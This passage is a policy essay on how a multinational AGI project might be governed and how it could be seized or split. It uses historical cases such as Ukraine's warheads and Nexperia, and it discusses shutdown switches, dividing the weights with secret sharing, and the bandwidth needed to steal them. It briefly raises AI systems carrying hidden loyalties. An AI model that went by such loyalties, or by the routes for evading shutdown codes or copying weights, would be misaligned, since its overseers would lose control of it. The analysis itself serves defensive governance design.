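| Short-range ("tactical") nuclear weapons | 2,500 to 2,600 | Possibly no coded locks | By May 1992 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 176, with 1,240 warheads | Moscow held the launch codes | 1994 to 1996 |
| Long-range bombers | 44, with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles | Russia had removed firing devices from stored warheads | 1994 to 1996 |

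Moscow removed the tactical weapons first. Some were as small as an artillery shell, and they needed little maintenance. The general who headed Russia's warhead directorate later wrote that not all of Russia's own tactical weapons had coded locks until 1993. In Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues' *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Polina Sinovets infers that those in Ukraine probably had none. If she is right, the weapons Moscow hurried to remove were the ones a new owner could most easily have used.

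In March 1992, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, halted the transfer of tactical nuclear weapons to Russia when about half had gone, because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling them. Russian officials threatened that any left behind "may be destroyed at their current locations". Transfers resumed within a month, after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling. On 6 May Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the weapons had left. The next day he said that all of them had, except the Black Sea Fleet's.

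Nobody has fully explained this. Pifer thinks that either the defence ministry had failed to tell the president or the Russians had not told Ukrainian officials. Sinovets blames the ministry, which she describes as heavily influenced by Russia. 19FortyFive's *Russia Got Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons* (2023) calls the removal surreptitious and suggests that Moscow timed it for Kravchuk's absence. If Sinovets is right, some officers who had just sworn an oath to Ukraine were still cooperating with Moscow without their president's knowledge.

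Moscow could wait longer for the missiles because only Yeltsin had the briefcase and code that could launch them. Kravchuk wanted a "blocking button" to stop a launch, but his specialists could not build one. Instead, he and the general in charge of the missiles in Ukraine, Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, shared a code that they passed on only by word of mouth. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out a launch order from Moscow without it. A launch needed two consents, as at NATO's bases, but no physical lock enforced Kravchuk's. His veto depended entirely on the general's loyalty, as Budjeryn writes in her exchange with Pifer and colleagues.

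American diplomats long assumed that Russians stood closest to the warheads in storage, with Ukrainians outside. In the autumn of 1993 Ukrainian officials questioned this and told them that only Ukrainian soldiers were there. Russian officials confirmed it and did not seem worried, since their officers had served beside the Ukrainians and trusted them. Even so, the Russians had taken the firing devices out of the stored warheads, and in May 1993 they told the American embassy that they had also removed the flight codes from the cruise missiles.

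### Could Ukraine have gained control?

Russian officers told *Time* that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need six months to a year. They had reason to exaggerate, because American pressure on Kyiv suited them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites Western analysts who estimated that Ukraine would need 12 to 18 months to gain full operational control. The article draws on archival work by the legal scholar George Bogden, who thinks the United States was wrong to push so hard for disarmament.

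Others think Ukraine could never realistically have kept the weapons. King's College London's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained on Ukrainian soil?* stresses that Moscow held the codes and that Ukraine lacked expertise and money. The Cato Institute quotes an official American history, according to which authority to launch "remained in Moscow". That is true of the early 1990s, but it doesn't settle what Ukrainian engineers could have done with the missiles later. American officials at the time thought Ukraine might gain the ability to launch on its own, though they considered Russia's alarm overstated.

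Much of the dispute comes from treating three tasks as one: getting past the controls, threatening a useful target and maintaining an arsenal for decades. Budjeryn accepts that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons "with some effort", but points out that the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so they were of little use against Russian targets closer than Vladivostok. Her objection is weaker for the bombers' cruise missiles, which Time's Russian sources said interested the Ukrainians most.

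Maintaining the arsenal would have been much harder. Soon after independence, missile force officers spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what this would require. The warheads would last 10 to 15 years at most. Ukraine could not enrich uranium and had no test site, and maintaining the arsenal would have cost billions of dollars while the economy was collapsing. The Kyiv Independent cites a 1990s estimate that Ukraine could have restored a nuclear capability in five to seven years.

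Ukraine could probably have made some of the weapons usable within a year or two if nobody had interfered. But Russia was watching and would have had that time to respond. The codes gave Moscow and Washington time to negotiate, though they could not have kept the weapons from Ukraine permanently.

### What Ukraine got for them

The United States wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet Union. Ukraine had declared in 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, that it meant to be free of nuclear weapons. In Lisbon in May 1992, it promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons. By then the argument was mostly about terms. Ukraine wanted security guarantees, help with the cost of destroying the missiles, and payment for the warheads' uranium, which could fuel power stations.

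Kravchuk and Yeltsin reached a deal in September 1993, at the same summit as the failed sale of the fleet. It also collapsed, partly because one of Kravchuk's advisers had reportedly crossed out "all" before "nuclear weapons". In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified an arms treaty on the condition that Ukraine would have to destroy only 42 per cent of the warheads. The United States then became more involved in the talks. On 12 January 1994 President Clinton stopped in Kyiv and found Kravchuk having second thoughts. The next evening in Moscow, he had to talk Yeltsin out of reopening the text.

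The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send every strategic warhead to Russia and get reactor fuel in return. So that neither side had to wait long, Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine shipped at least 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million so that fuel deliveries could start, and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. The governments put two terms they did not want to announce in private letters: a deadline of 1 June 1996 for transferring the last warhead, and compensation for the tactical weapons Ukraine had already sent to Russia. Russia later agreed to write off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debt for the tactical weapons.

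The first 60 warheads left Ukraine for Russia in March 1994. That December, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances that they would respect its borders. The last two trains carrying warheads left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline.

Ukraine could not launch the missiles, but it got all this because Russia needed its cooperation to collect the warheads. A partner in a joint AGI project that held part of the model weights, or a copy it could not run, might bargain in the same way. Unlike Ukraine with its warheads, the partner could also keep a copy of whatever it sold. Time may matter even more, since a model could lose most of its value much faster than a warhead does.

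Ukraine gave up its weapons in return for promises, and it had no way to get them back when Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Yuriy Kostenko, who negotiated for Ukraine in 1993, considers the handover a mistake. Budjeryn still thinks it was right. She found little sign that people in Kyiv in the early 1990s expected a major war with Russia, so few of them could have taken that risk into account in the deal.

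## How a joint AGI project would resemble a military coalition and how it would differ

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear missiles on its territory, but Russia had the launch codes. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a joint project in which nine governments would share the codes from the start. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks companies are more likely to make AI systems behave as intended for ordinary commercial reasons.

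### Nine founders and 52 per cent of the votes

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, on which the chip industry depends. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Members would need the project's approval to train very large models, defined as those that take more than 10²⁷ calculations to train.

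Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent, an average of less than 2 per cent each. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the system, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights, and what principles it must follow, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person.

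The small founders' power comes almost entirely from the rule about six founders. Any four of them could block a major decision, although they would have only about 7 or 8 per cent of the votes. The rule about two thirds of the votes might restrain the United States much less than it appears to. Companies may buy shares in the project but may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be

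52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 0.675,

which is just over two thirds.

Enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could veto enforcement against itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can. The other members could not hold it to the treaty by voting alone.

The project would contract the work to one or more companies instead of employing the researchers itself. MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers would not be on loan from governments, and the plan relies on votes and machines, rather than a mix of nationalities, to protect against a seizure.

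Nationality matters more in the bargaining before the project begins. MacAskill suggests that other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects if the United States refused to share control. This resembles a threat to recall a military contingent, but a government can order a battalion home, whereas it would need a law to stop a programmer from taking a job in California. He also thinks that foreign researchers would be more willing to help if the United States would not end up wholly dominant.

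### Shutdown switches

Half of the project's computing would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres. MacAskill includes the switches mainly in case the United States tries to take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

A switch that stops the whole project would be stronger than a red card, which takes only one country's troops out of an operation. If any one founding country could use the switch, even a small one such as New Zealand could stop everyone's work.

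MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this. A footnote to Forethought's plan gives a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time. The deterrent effect would depend on the fractions. If they matched the founders' investments, the eight smaller founders would together own 15 ÷ 67, or about 22 per cent, of the founders' chips. If they destroyed theirs, the United States would still have the other 78 per cent.

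Remote switches may also conflict with good security. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project that the US government runs alone. Its data centres would have no connection to outside networks, to prevent electronic break-ins, so nobody could shut them down remotely. To stop a training run, the president would have to give the order to a designated person inside the project.

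In a joint project with the same precautions, each founder would need its own representative on site. The guards would have to let that person reach the switch, and in half of the data centres the guards would probably be Americans. The American keys to the Thor missiles in Britain had a similar weakness.

Engineers could reduce this problem by making the data centres stop unless they receive regular permission. Each founder might send a new signed code every week, by courier if necessary, and the machines would shut down if fewer than six codes arrived. A host government could not then keep the machines running by turning the couriers away, but with enough time and skilled engineers it might still alter the machines to run without the codes.

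### Dividing the weights

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights, if this proves technically feasible, and give each founder part of the key. Nobody could unlock the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. He mentions Shamir's secret sharing as a suitable method, which splits a secret into parts that are useless until enough of them are combined.

In the simplest version, the secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Suppose the line is

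y = 7 + 3x,

so the secret is 7. One partner receives the point (1, 10), another receives (2, 13) and another receives (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. A partner with only one point learns nothing, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six partners instead of two, the designer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that five points give away nothing at all.

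Under the rule as MacAskill states it, any six of the nine founders could unlock the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 leave out the United States. Six of the smaller founders could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, while the United States would need five partners. An American negotiator would probably ask for a veto.

Divided weights are safest when the model is not in use. Computers normally need the weights in readable form to train or run a model, and whoever controls the building then may be able to copy them. A project that used its best model all day would keep the weights readable all that time. Anyone who saved a readable copy would no longer need the founders' consent to use the model.

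Davidson and Hadshar, who discuss whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one, tentatively think that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress their uncertainty. They doubt that checks of any kind would be enough. Competition between several projects limits each of them whether or not its leaders agree, whereas the leaders of a single project could go back on a policy. They ask what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had "huge amounts of power". Shutdown switches would partly help, provided that a founder used them early. A government that waited for proof of a takeover might find that the other side no longer needed the foreign data centres.

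### Other designs

An American-led AGI project could give allies much less say than a military coalition does. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that the US government would make the decisions and that the computers would be in the United States, where American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Allies would hear about decisions and comment on them, but would probably have no vote. Belfield thinks the United States would still have to keep most of them more or less content, because they could object or withdraw.

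A partner's threat to withdraw is weaker once the partners have paid for the data centres, because those would stay in the United States. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. As Belfield notes, they had no part in its decisions, and after the war the United States denied them the bomb. Some allies would have more leverage in an AGI project, because it would need a new generation of chips every year or two. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are essential for making those chips.

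American vetting could also leave few foreigners in the project. Belfield points out that many secure government sites admit only citizens, sometimes only those born in the country. If an AGI project did the same, a plotter would need no foreign accomplices, and the main argument for a multinational staff would no longer apply. The sponsors would have to decide whether they feared spies or a seizure by the host more.

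Belfield also discusses the physicist Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important spy in the Manhattan Project. Fuchs was a German refugee with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union. Several of the other Soviet spies were Americans, so citizenship was a poor guide to which country a member of the project would help.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would pool their computers and "call home" leading researchers with good salaries and a project they could believe in. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or now work in countries other than those two. This count includes people who left those countries long ago, so it probably overstates how many would come back.

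The members of such a partnership would have a strong reason to stay together. In October 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues, the six G7 countries other than the United States had combined computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. A member that left with its own data centres would have only a fraction of that 79,000 and could hardly compete with the project.

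Other proposals would put the work in a single laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes "the world's only advanced AI facility", with a ban on such work everywhere else. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes as its model the high-containment laboratories where biologists handle the most dangerous germs. A single site is easier to guard against outsiders. It is also easier for the host country to seize, because the host's police can surround all of it, as German police could have done to NATO's radar aircraft at Geilenkirchen.

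*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two rivals jointly back one laboratory. Two partners cannot use a majority rule such as six founders out of nine. Either both must consent, so each can halt the work, or one can act alone.

Of these designs, the least like a multinational force would be a listed company that developed AGI and sold shares to governments and private investors around the world. Foreign governments could vote or sell their shares, but they could not recall staff, and the company would keep the money it had already raised. Its protection against seizure would come from property law and from rich investors who did not want to lose their stakes.

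### Soldiers and engineers compared

Proposals for joint AGI projects contain little about what staff would do if the project and their home government gave them opposite orders. The comparison in this table is therefore inferred from the military record, not taken from the proposals.

| | Contingent in a military coalition | Government staff on loan to an AGI project | Company staff, as in Forethought's plan |
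|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs and can punish them | The home government | Mostly the home government | The company, and the courts where they work |
| Who can recall them | The home government, by one order to the whole unit | The home government, person by person | No government, though one could forbid its citizens to work there |
| Contact with capitals | Often daily, through a national chain of command | Usually slight until there is a dispute | Mainly through the governments' representatives on the board |
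| Where the asset sits | With the contingent that brought it | In the data centres, wherever those are | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| What a government gains by defecting | Usually fewer casualties or less trouble at home | A copy of the model, or control of the project | A copy of the model, or control of the project |
| How fast events move | Hours to refuse, a night to seize an airfield, weeks to leave | Possibly minutes to copy a model, months to train the next | Possibly minutes to copy a model, months to train the next |

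The sponsors can choose who employs the staff, and if a company employs them, a government would lose most of its power to order them home.

The designers of a joint AGI project would have limited control over what a member could gain by defecting. Governments that disobeyed a joint military command mostly wanted to stay out of an operation, whereas every member of an AGI project would have some use for the model, and the host country would already have the computers on its territory. Seizures might therefore be more common, relative to refusals, than they have been in multinational forces.

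Seizing a model could also be much faster than seizing Pristina airfield, which the Russians needed a night to reach. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, its file contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second would take about 27 minutes.

The project could slow a thief down by limiting the only line out of the data centre to a million bits a second. The same copy would then take about 185 days, and the line could still carry thousands of words of text every second. The guards would mostly have to worry about someone carrying out a disk.

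### Restrictions without casualties

A serious weakness in the comparison is that governments imposed many of their caveats in Afghanistan to keep their soldiers alive, and engineers face no such danger. The number of caveats in Afghanistan therefore doesn't show how often a government would restrict its engineers, and routine work on an AGI project would probably run more smoothly than patrols in Kandahar did.

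But governments have also held their people back when few lives, if any, were at stake. Germany's refusal to let others use its reconnaissance photographs for counter-terrorism did not protect any German soldiers. Safety also does not explain why Germany withdrew its airmen from the Libya flights in 2011 while sending others to Afghanistan. Guinea, Morocco and the other governments that left the Congo in 1961 objected to what the UN had let happen to Lumumba.

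Governments in a joint AGI project would have many things to object to in this way. They might disagree about military uses, who gets a new model first, or whether to keep training a system that some of them consider dangerous. A parliament might vote against helping to build an autonomous weapon even if it would never ask about an engineer's daily work.

Safety rules could provide a respectable way to make such a refusal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord.

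The drawback, which Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, is that someone could use a safety concern as cover for sabotage. A ministry could quietly encourage its nationals to find a reason for concern whenever it disliked a run. The director might not be able to tell whether the concern was genuine, just as a force commander might not know whether to believe a colonel who reports that half the vehicles are under repair. Requiring senior approval to extend a stop beyond the first hour would limit the damage while keeping the right to stop, which the project would need if the danger were real.

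### A model can be in two places

A government that copies a model leaves the project's copy in place, so some of the military record does not apply to a joint AGI project, particularly the long bargaining over who gets what.

Copying the model might make a break-up calmer, since each partner could leave with a complete copy and would not need to fight over the original. Belfield considers a version of this as a way of sharing the benefits, in which the project would send the finished weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, under inspection. No member would then have to steal the model. But each would have a working system on its own territory, and a government that stopped obeying the licence could keep using it whatever the inspectors reported.

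A stolen copy of the model would be worth less to a government with few chips, which could run it only on a small scale and would find it hard to train a better one. Its value might also fall quickly. Abecassis and colleagues reported in 2025 that some open models, whose weights anybody can download, were only about three months behind the best closed models in certain abilities. They expect governments to stop companies from releasing the most dangerous models, which would keep a stolen copy valuable for longer.

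Encryption makes the weights more like the warheads in Ukraine, because a party can hold them without being able to use them. The history of nuclear weapons is therefore a better guide to a project that divides its weights than to one that keeps them on an ordinary server, where espionage like that of Klaus Fuchs is a closer comparison.

### Loyalty to a company

AI researchers may care more about their colleagues or their employer than about their government. The surveys of officials on loan to the European Commission support this for ordinary working days, but not for a crisis. AI researchers probably have more reason than those officials to be loyal to their employer. Belfield notes that the companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, so a researcher who sabotaged the project for their government could lose a fortune.

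This makes a split along national lines less likely in a project like MacAskill's. But it creates another group that could break away, because a contracted company is much like a military contingent. Its people arrive together and know their own hierarchy, and their chief executive can promote or dismiss them. If the company's leaders quarrelled with the project's board, the researchers might well follow the leaders, and the nine governments would have no other contingent to rely on.

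The company would also have a home government. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the US Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". How far this power would extend to an AGI developer is disputed. If it did apply, a Canadian researcher in San Francisco could end up working for the US government while staying in the same job, and might not think of it as taking sides.

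Hiring several companies from different countries would help with this, but it would also bring national blocks back into the project. If AI systems did most of the work, the nationality of the staff would matter less under any of these arrangements.

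## Whether a crisis would bring collusion, deadlock or a national split

A joint AGI project roughly on the lines of MacAskill's plan might have nine founding governments. A company would do most of the work, with some engineers on loan from ministries. Half of the computers would be in the United States and the rest would be spread among the other founders. Nobody could unlock the model weights unless six founders agreed. Such a project could face a director who wants power, a host government that wants the project for itself, or a quarrel between two of its members.

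### A director who wants power

A director would give orders through the project's ordinary management, and most of them would look routine. Staff might hear that security reviews now go to a different office, or that fewer people will have access to the newest model. Hardly anyone would see enough to recognise a plot, so most people would obey for a while.

Once staff became suspicious, a lot would depend on whom they could call. An engineer on loan can call a ministry at home that gains nothing from the director's success. That ministry can recall its people, withhold its part of the key and warn the other eight governments. The habit of following one's own government, which caused force commanders so much trouble, would be useful here.

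Company staff have no national ministry to call for instructions, and the French Foreign Legion is a worrying precedent for them. The Legion recruits foreigners directly into the French army, so their own governments have no say in what they do. In April 1961 a group of former generals in Algiers revolted against President Charles de Gaulle, who was preparing to give up Algeria. The Legion's first parachute regiment followed its French officers into the revolt. It took an active part, and France disbanded it for doing so, according to foreignlegion.info's *1st Foreign Parachute Regiment*. The men blew up their camp before they left, as New Zealand Press Association's *France To Disband Foreign Legion Unit* reported.

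The revolt lasted less than a week. Mitsuishi, in *De Gaulle's 'victoire du transistor' of 1961 against Generals' Putsch*, attributes this to transistor radios and passive resistance. De Gaulle bypassed the commanders by broadcasting an appeal that conscripts in Algeria heard on their own radios, and many of them then declined to help the generals. A joint AGI project would need a similar way for its board to speak to the staff without going through the director. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends protected channels for emergencies and formal dissent, which would carry messages from the staff to the board.

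None of this would help much if AI systems did most of the work, because the project could continue even if nine governments recalled every engineer they had lent. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups considers a chief executive who replaces employees with obedient AI systems, which could then pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation of models. The study recommends security that restrains senior executives as well as outsiders, and audits for hidden loyalties, though it warns that such loyalties could be very hard to detect.

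The director would run the machines but would not physically control the data centres, which are on the territory of governments that have police and can cut off the electricity. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* makes a similar point about private companies: a government can watch a company that is becoming too powerful and take it over by force. If anyone notices a director's plot in time, it will therefore probably end with the host government's officers inside the data centre, and they may not want to leave.

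### A host government that takes over

A host government could take control of the project without conspiring with anyone. Its leader could declare the project vital to national security and sign an emergency order, and the company's lawyers might well advise it to comply. The guards and most of the host-country citizens on the staff would be following what looked like the law. Foreign staff would have to choose whether to stay, and their governments would probably tell them to leave.

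Some of the host's own citizens might object. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was defending limits on how the military could use its models. ExoBrain, a weekly newsletter, reported that more than 300 employees of Google and 60 of OpenAI, both rivals of Anthropic, signed a petition supporting Anthropic. But signing a petition is much less risky than defying an order, and the threat was not aimed at the signatories' employers.

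A better guide to what would follow is Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech. In late September 2025 Dutch officials used a Cold War-era law to take effective control of the company on national security grounds, according to The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*. People close to the matter told Bloomberg that they acted partly because Nexperia's Chinese chief executive had planned to ship machines away from sites in Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China (*Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure*, 2025). In October a Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

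The Dutch now controlled the headquarters, but much of the assembly work was in China. Beijing banned Nexperia from exporting certain goods. According to DealStreetAsia's *Nexperia says Chinese unit operating as usual amid tensions with the Netherlands*, the Chinese unit told its employees that they could reject "external instructions" unless its Chinese legal representative had approved them, and that it would keep paying their salaries. Nexperia's headquarters said in its *Update on company developments* (2025) that the unit had also misappropriated corporate seals, opened unauthorised bank accounts and directed customers to pay into them.

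Nexperia's Chinese unit refused to pay for wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Headquarters then stopped supplying them to a Chinese plant that had handled about half of the company's volume, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025).

The Dutch minister suspended the order in November 2025, but the company remained split. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reported that by September 2026 the Chinese side had rebuilt its supply chain and the plant was working again. Headquarters had arranged its own replacements. It had also lost control of five subsidiaries and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half of that year's revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). In November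 2026 the court-appointed officials denied planning to divide the company. Wingtech said the officials themselves had proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Nexperia's staff all worked for one corporate group, and no government had lent them to it. But a local unit paid the Chinese employees under Chinese law, and that was enough for the group to split at a national border once two governments quarrelled over it. A project like MacAskill's, with a contracted company and half of its machines abroad, could split in the same way.

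Partners could also try to make a seized project useless by withdrawing their people, but the Suez Canal suggests this may not work. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the canal in July 1956, and two-thirds of the pilots walked out that September. TIME's *Under New Management* reported that 301 ships passed through safely in about a week after the walkout, which was easier because some British and French ships were going round Africa instead. According to Hansard (1958), the MP Emrys Hughes said in Parliament that the foreign secretary had instigated the walkout and that the canal was now carrying more ships than before it.

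Many people outside Egypt knew how to guide a ship. A joint AGI project might depend on a few dozen people whom nobody could replace within a year, in which case a walkout would do more damage. But a host with an AI system that could do research would need those people less each month.

The host would also probably hold most of the computing hardware, even if the treaty called for an even division. Europe's major reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon and Anthropic's single site at New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Australia and South Korea, both founders in MacAskill's plan, have no large concentration of AI chips publicly known to be in operation. The half of the project's computing power outside the United States would mostly have to be built first.

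If the weights were encrypted when the host seized the data centres, it would have the chips but could not read the weights. It would then have to bargain with the other founders or train a new model. If the weights were in use, and so readable, the host would have a working system the same day.

### Two members that fall out

A quarrel between members is the most likely of these crises, because it can happen without anyone wanting power. One government might think a training run dangerous while another thinks that stopping it would give a rival the lead. Each would instruct its own people, and the director would receive conflicting demands with no authority to choose between them. Staff on loan would probably do what national contingents have mostly done, which is stay in place and decline to help. Company staff would keep working until someone with a key or a switch stopped them.

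The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and three co-authors, describes such a quarrel in some detail. It recommends a deal between the United States and China instead of a single project. Under the deal, dozens of companies in several countries would develop AI in full public view, and the two powers would accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either could destroy the other's AI computers but would lose its own. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

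The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is only half an agreement, because the plan explains how each side could destroy the other's computers but provides no procedure for settling a dispute before then. The critic suspects the procedure is missing because any version Washington could accept would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus muddling through would still be better than no deal.

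The critic also points out that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a warning that AI had become dangerous would depend on agreement among experts who often disagree. Governments would therefore worry that the other side might destroy the computers for some other reason, or by mistake.

Voting rules would help a joint AGI project by giving its members an agreed way to settle disagreements. But a major decision under MacAskill's rules needs the votes of six founders, so four could block it indefinitely. Deadlock is the most likely outcome, and it can become a split without anyone deciding on one. At Nexperia, one side withheld money and the other withheld wafers, and while each waited for the other to give in, each found a replacement for what it lacked.

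### What a voting threshold protects against

Some illustrative arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how differently these dangers respond to a rule that six of nine governments must agree. Suppose that each government would join a plot to misuse the project with probability 0.1, and that each decides independently. There are 84 ways to choose six governments from nine, so the chance that exactly six join is

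84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00006.

Adding the chances of seven, eight or nine hardly changes the figure.

Now suppose that the host government would try to seize the project alone with probability 0.1, and that having the machines on its territory is enough for success half the time. The chance of a successful seizure is

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05,

which is nearly 800 times higher.

In Forethought's plan, MacAskill argues for a coalition of democracies because few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. This reasoning holds for decisions put to a vote, but it doesn't cover a host country that sends in the police without one.

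The host's chance would fall to that of the six governments only if possession of the machines were enough less than one time in 1,500. Raising the threshold from six founders to seven would barely affect the total risk. Reducing the chance that possession is enough from one half to one tenth would cut the host's chance from 0.05 to 0.01, so a project with limited political capital should probably use it to settle where the machines are and who can stop them.

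The result of the first calculation also depends mostly on the assumption that governments decide independently. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance of a shock that would move six governments at once, such as a war scare or a report that a rival is weeks away from AGI. The chance that six agree is then slightly over 0.05, about the same as the host's chance of seizing the project alone, so the threshold no longer offers an advantage. Nine allies that share intelligence would read the same alarming report at about the same time. They might even be right to act on it, but the rule works the same way whether the emergency is real or a pretext.

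Staff who obey their home governments are an obstacle to a rogue director, because up to nine governments, none of which the director controls, can each withhold their nationals. But if the host government is the plotter, that obedience helps it, because its nationals already work in the building, know the systems and regard its orders as lawful. Training staff to ignore their governments would weaken this advantage, but the project would also lose the people most likely to warn about a rogue director.

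### Whether a split is safer than a seizure

If the protections fail, a split has a large advantage over a unified seizure because no single person or government ends up with all the power. Several governments would have advanced AI, and each could resist the others. They could also negotiate again after falling out, whereas a successful dictator might be impossible to remove because, according to Forethought's study of coups, AI could keep one in power indefinitely.

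In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar consider the opposite of a split, a merger of Western projects. A merger would end the race between those projects, but it would concentrate power and leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI. A split would reverse these effects. *AI 2040* favors having many companies in many countries, partly out of concern that a tiny group could otherwise end up controlling the only superintelligent systems.

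The first argument against a split is that it would set off a race between the former partners. One of the main reasons for a joint project is that a developer with no close rival can pause without being overtaken, and MacAskill thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. After a split, each side would know roughly what the other could do, because they had worked together, and neither would trust the other to slow down. Governments left without a model might also start a new project together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership of middle powers could feasibly build frontier models, and a government that believed this would have less reason to drop out of the race.

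A split could also lead to violence. Forethought's plan mentions cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats countries might make if the United States pursued AGI alone. A government that had paid for part of the project, and then lost it, would have a stronger grievance than one that was never a member. After months of conferences and proposals failed to resolve the Suez crisis, Britain and France secretly arranged with Israel to attack Egypt, as Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* recounts. They withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal. Nexperia's split cost a great deal of money but involved no soldiers, though losing access to its products is much less frightening than losing access to AGI would be.

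Whether a split would be safer than a seizure depends mostly on how evenly the project divided. If it broke into parts of similar strength before anyone had a very powerful system, a split would probably be safer, because each part could still check the others. If the host kept most of the chips and the best model, the result would be close to a seizure, and several angry governments outside might feel they had to act quickly. The United States has far more computing power than its likely partners, so an American break with them would at present be uneven.

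### Who employs the staff and how they work together

If the project employs people directly, no ministry can recall them, which would help most in a quarrel between members. But as the Foreign Legion shows, people who depend on an organisation for their pay and prospects may follow whoever runs it, so direct employment can strengthen a rogue director. The project could reduce this danger by letting the board, not the director, decide on dismissals and promotions. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further, giving the board legal power to approve or reject new training runs and protecting whistleblowers.

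Nexperia's experience suggests that payroll arrangements also matter. If each site had its own local employer, bank account and legal representative, the project would contain national blocks even if its organisation chart showed none. A single central employer would be harder to divide, but the government of the country where it was based could take it over.

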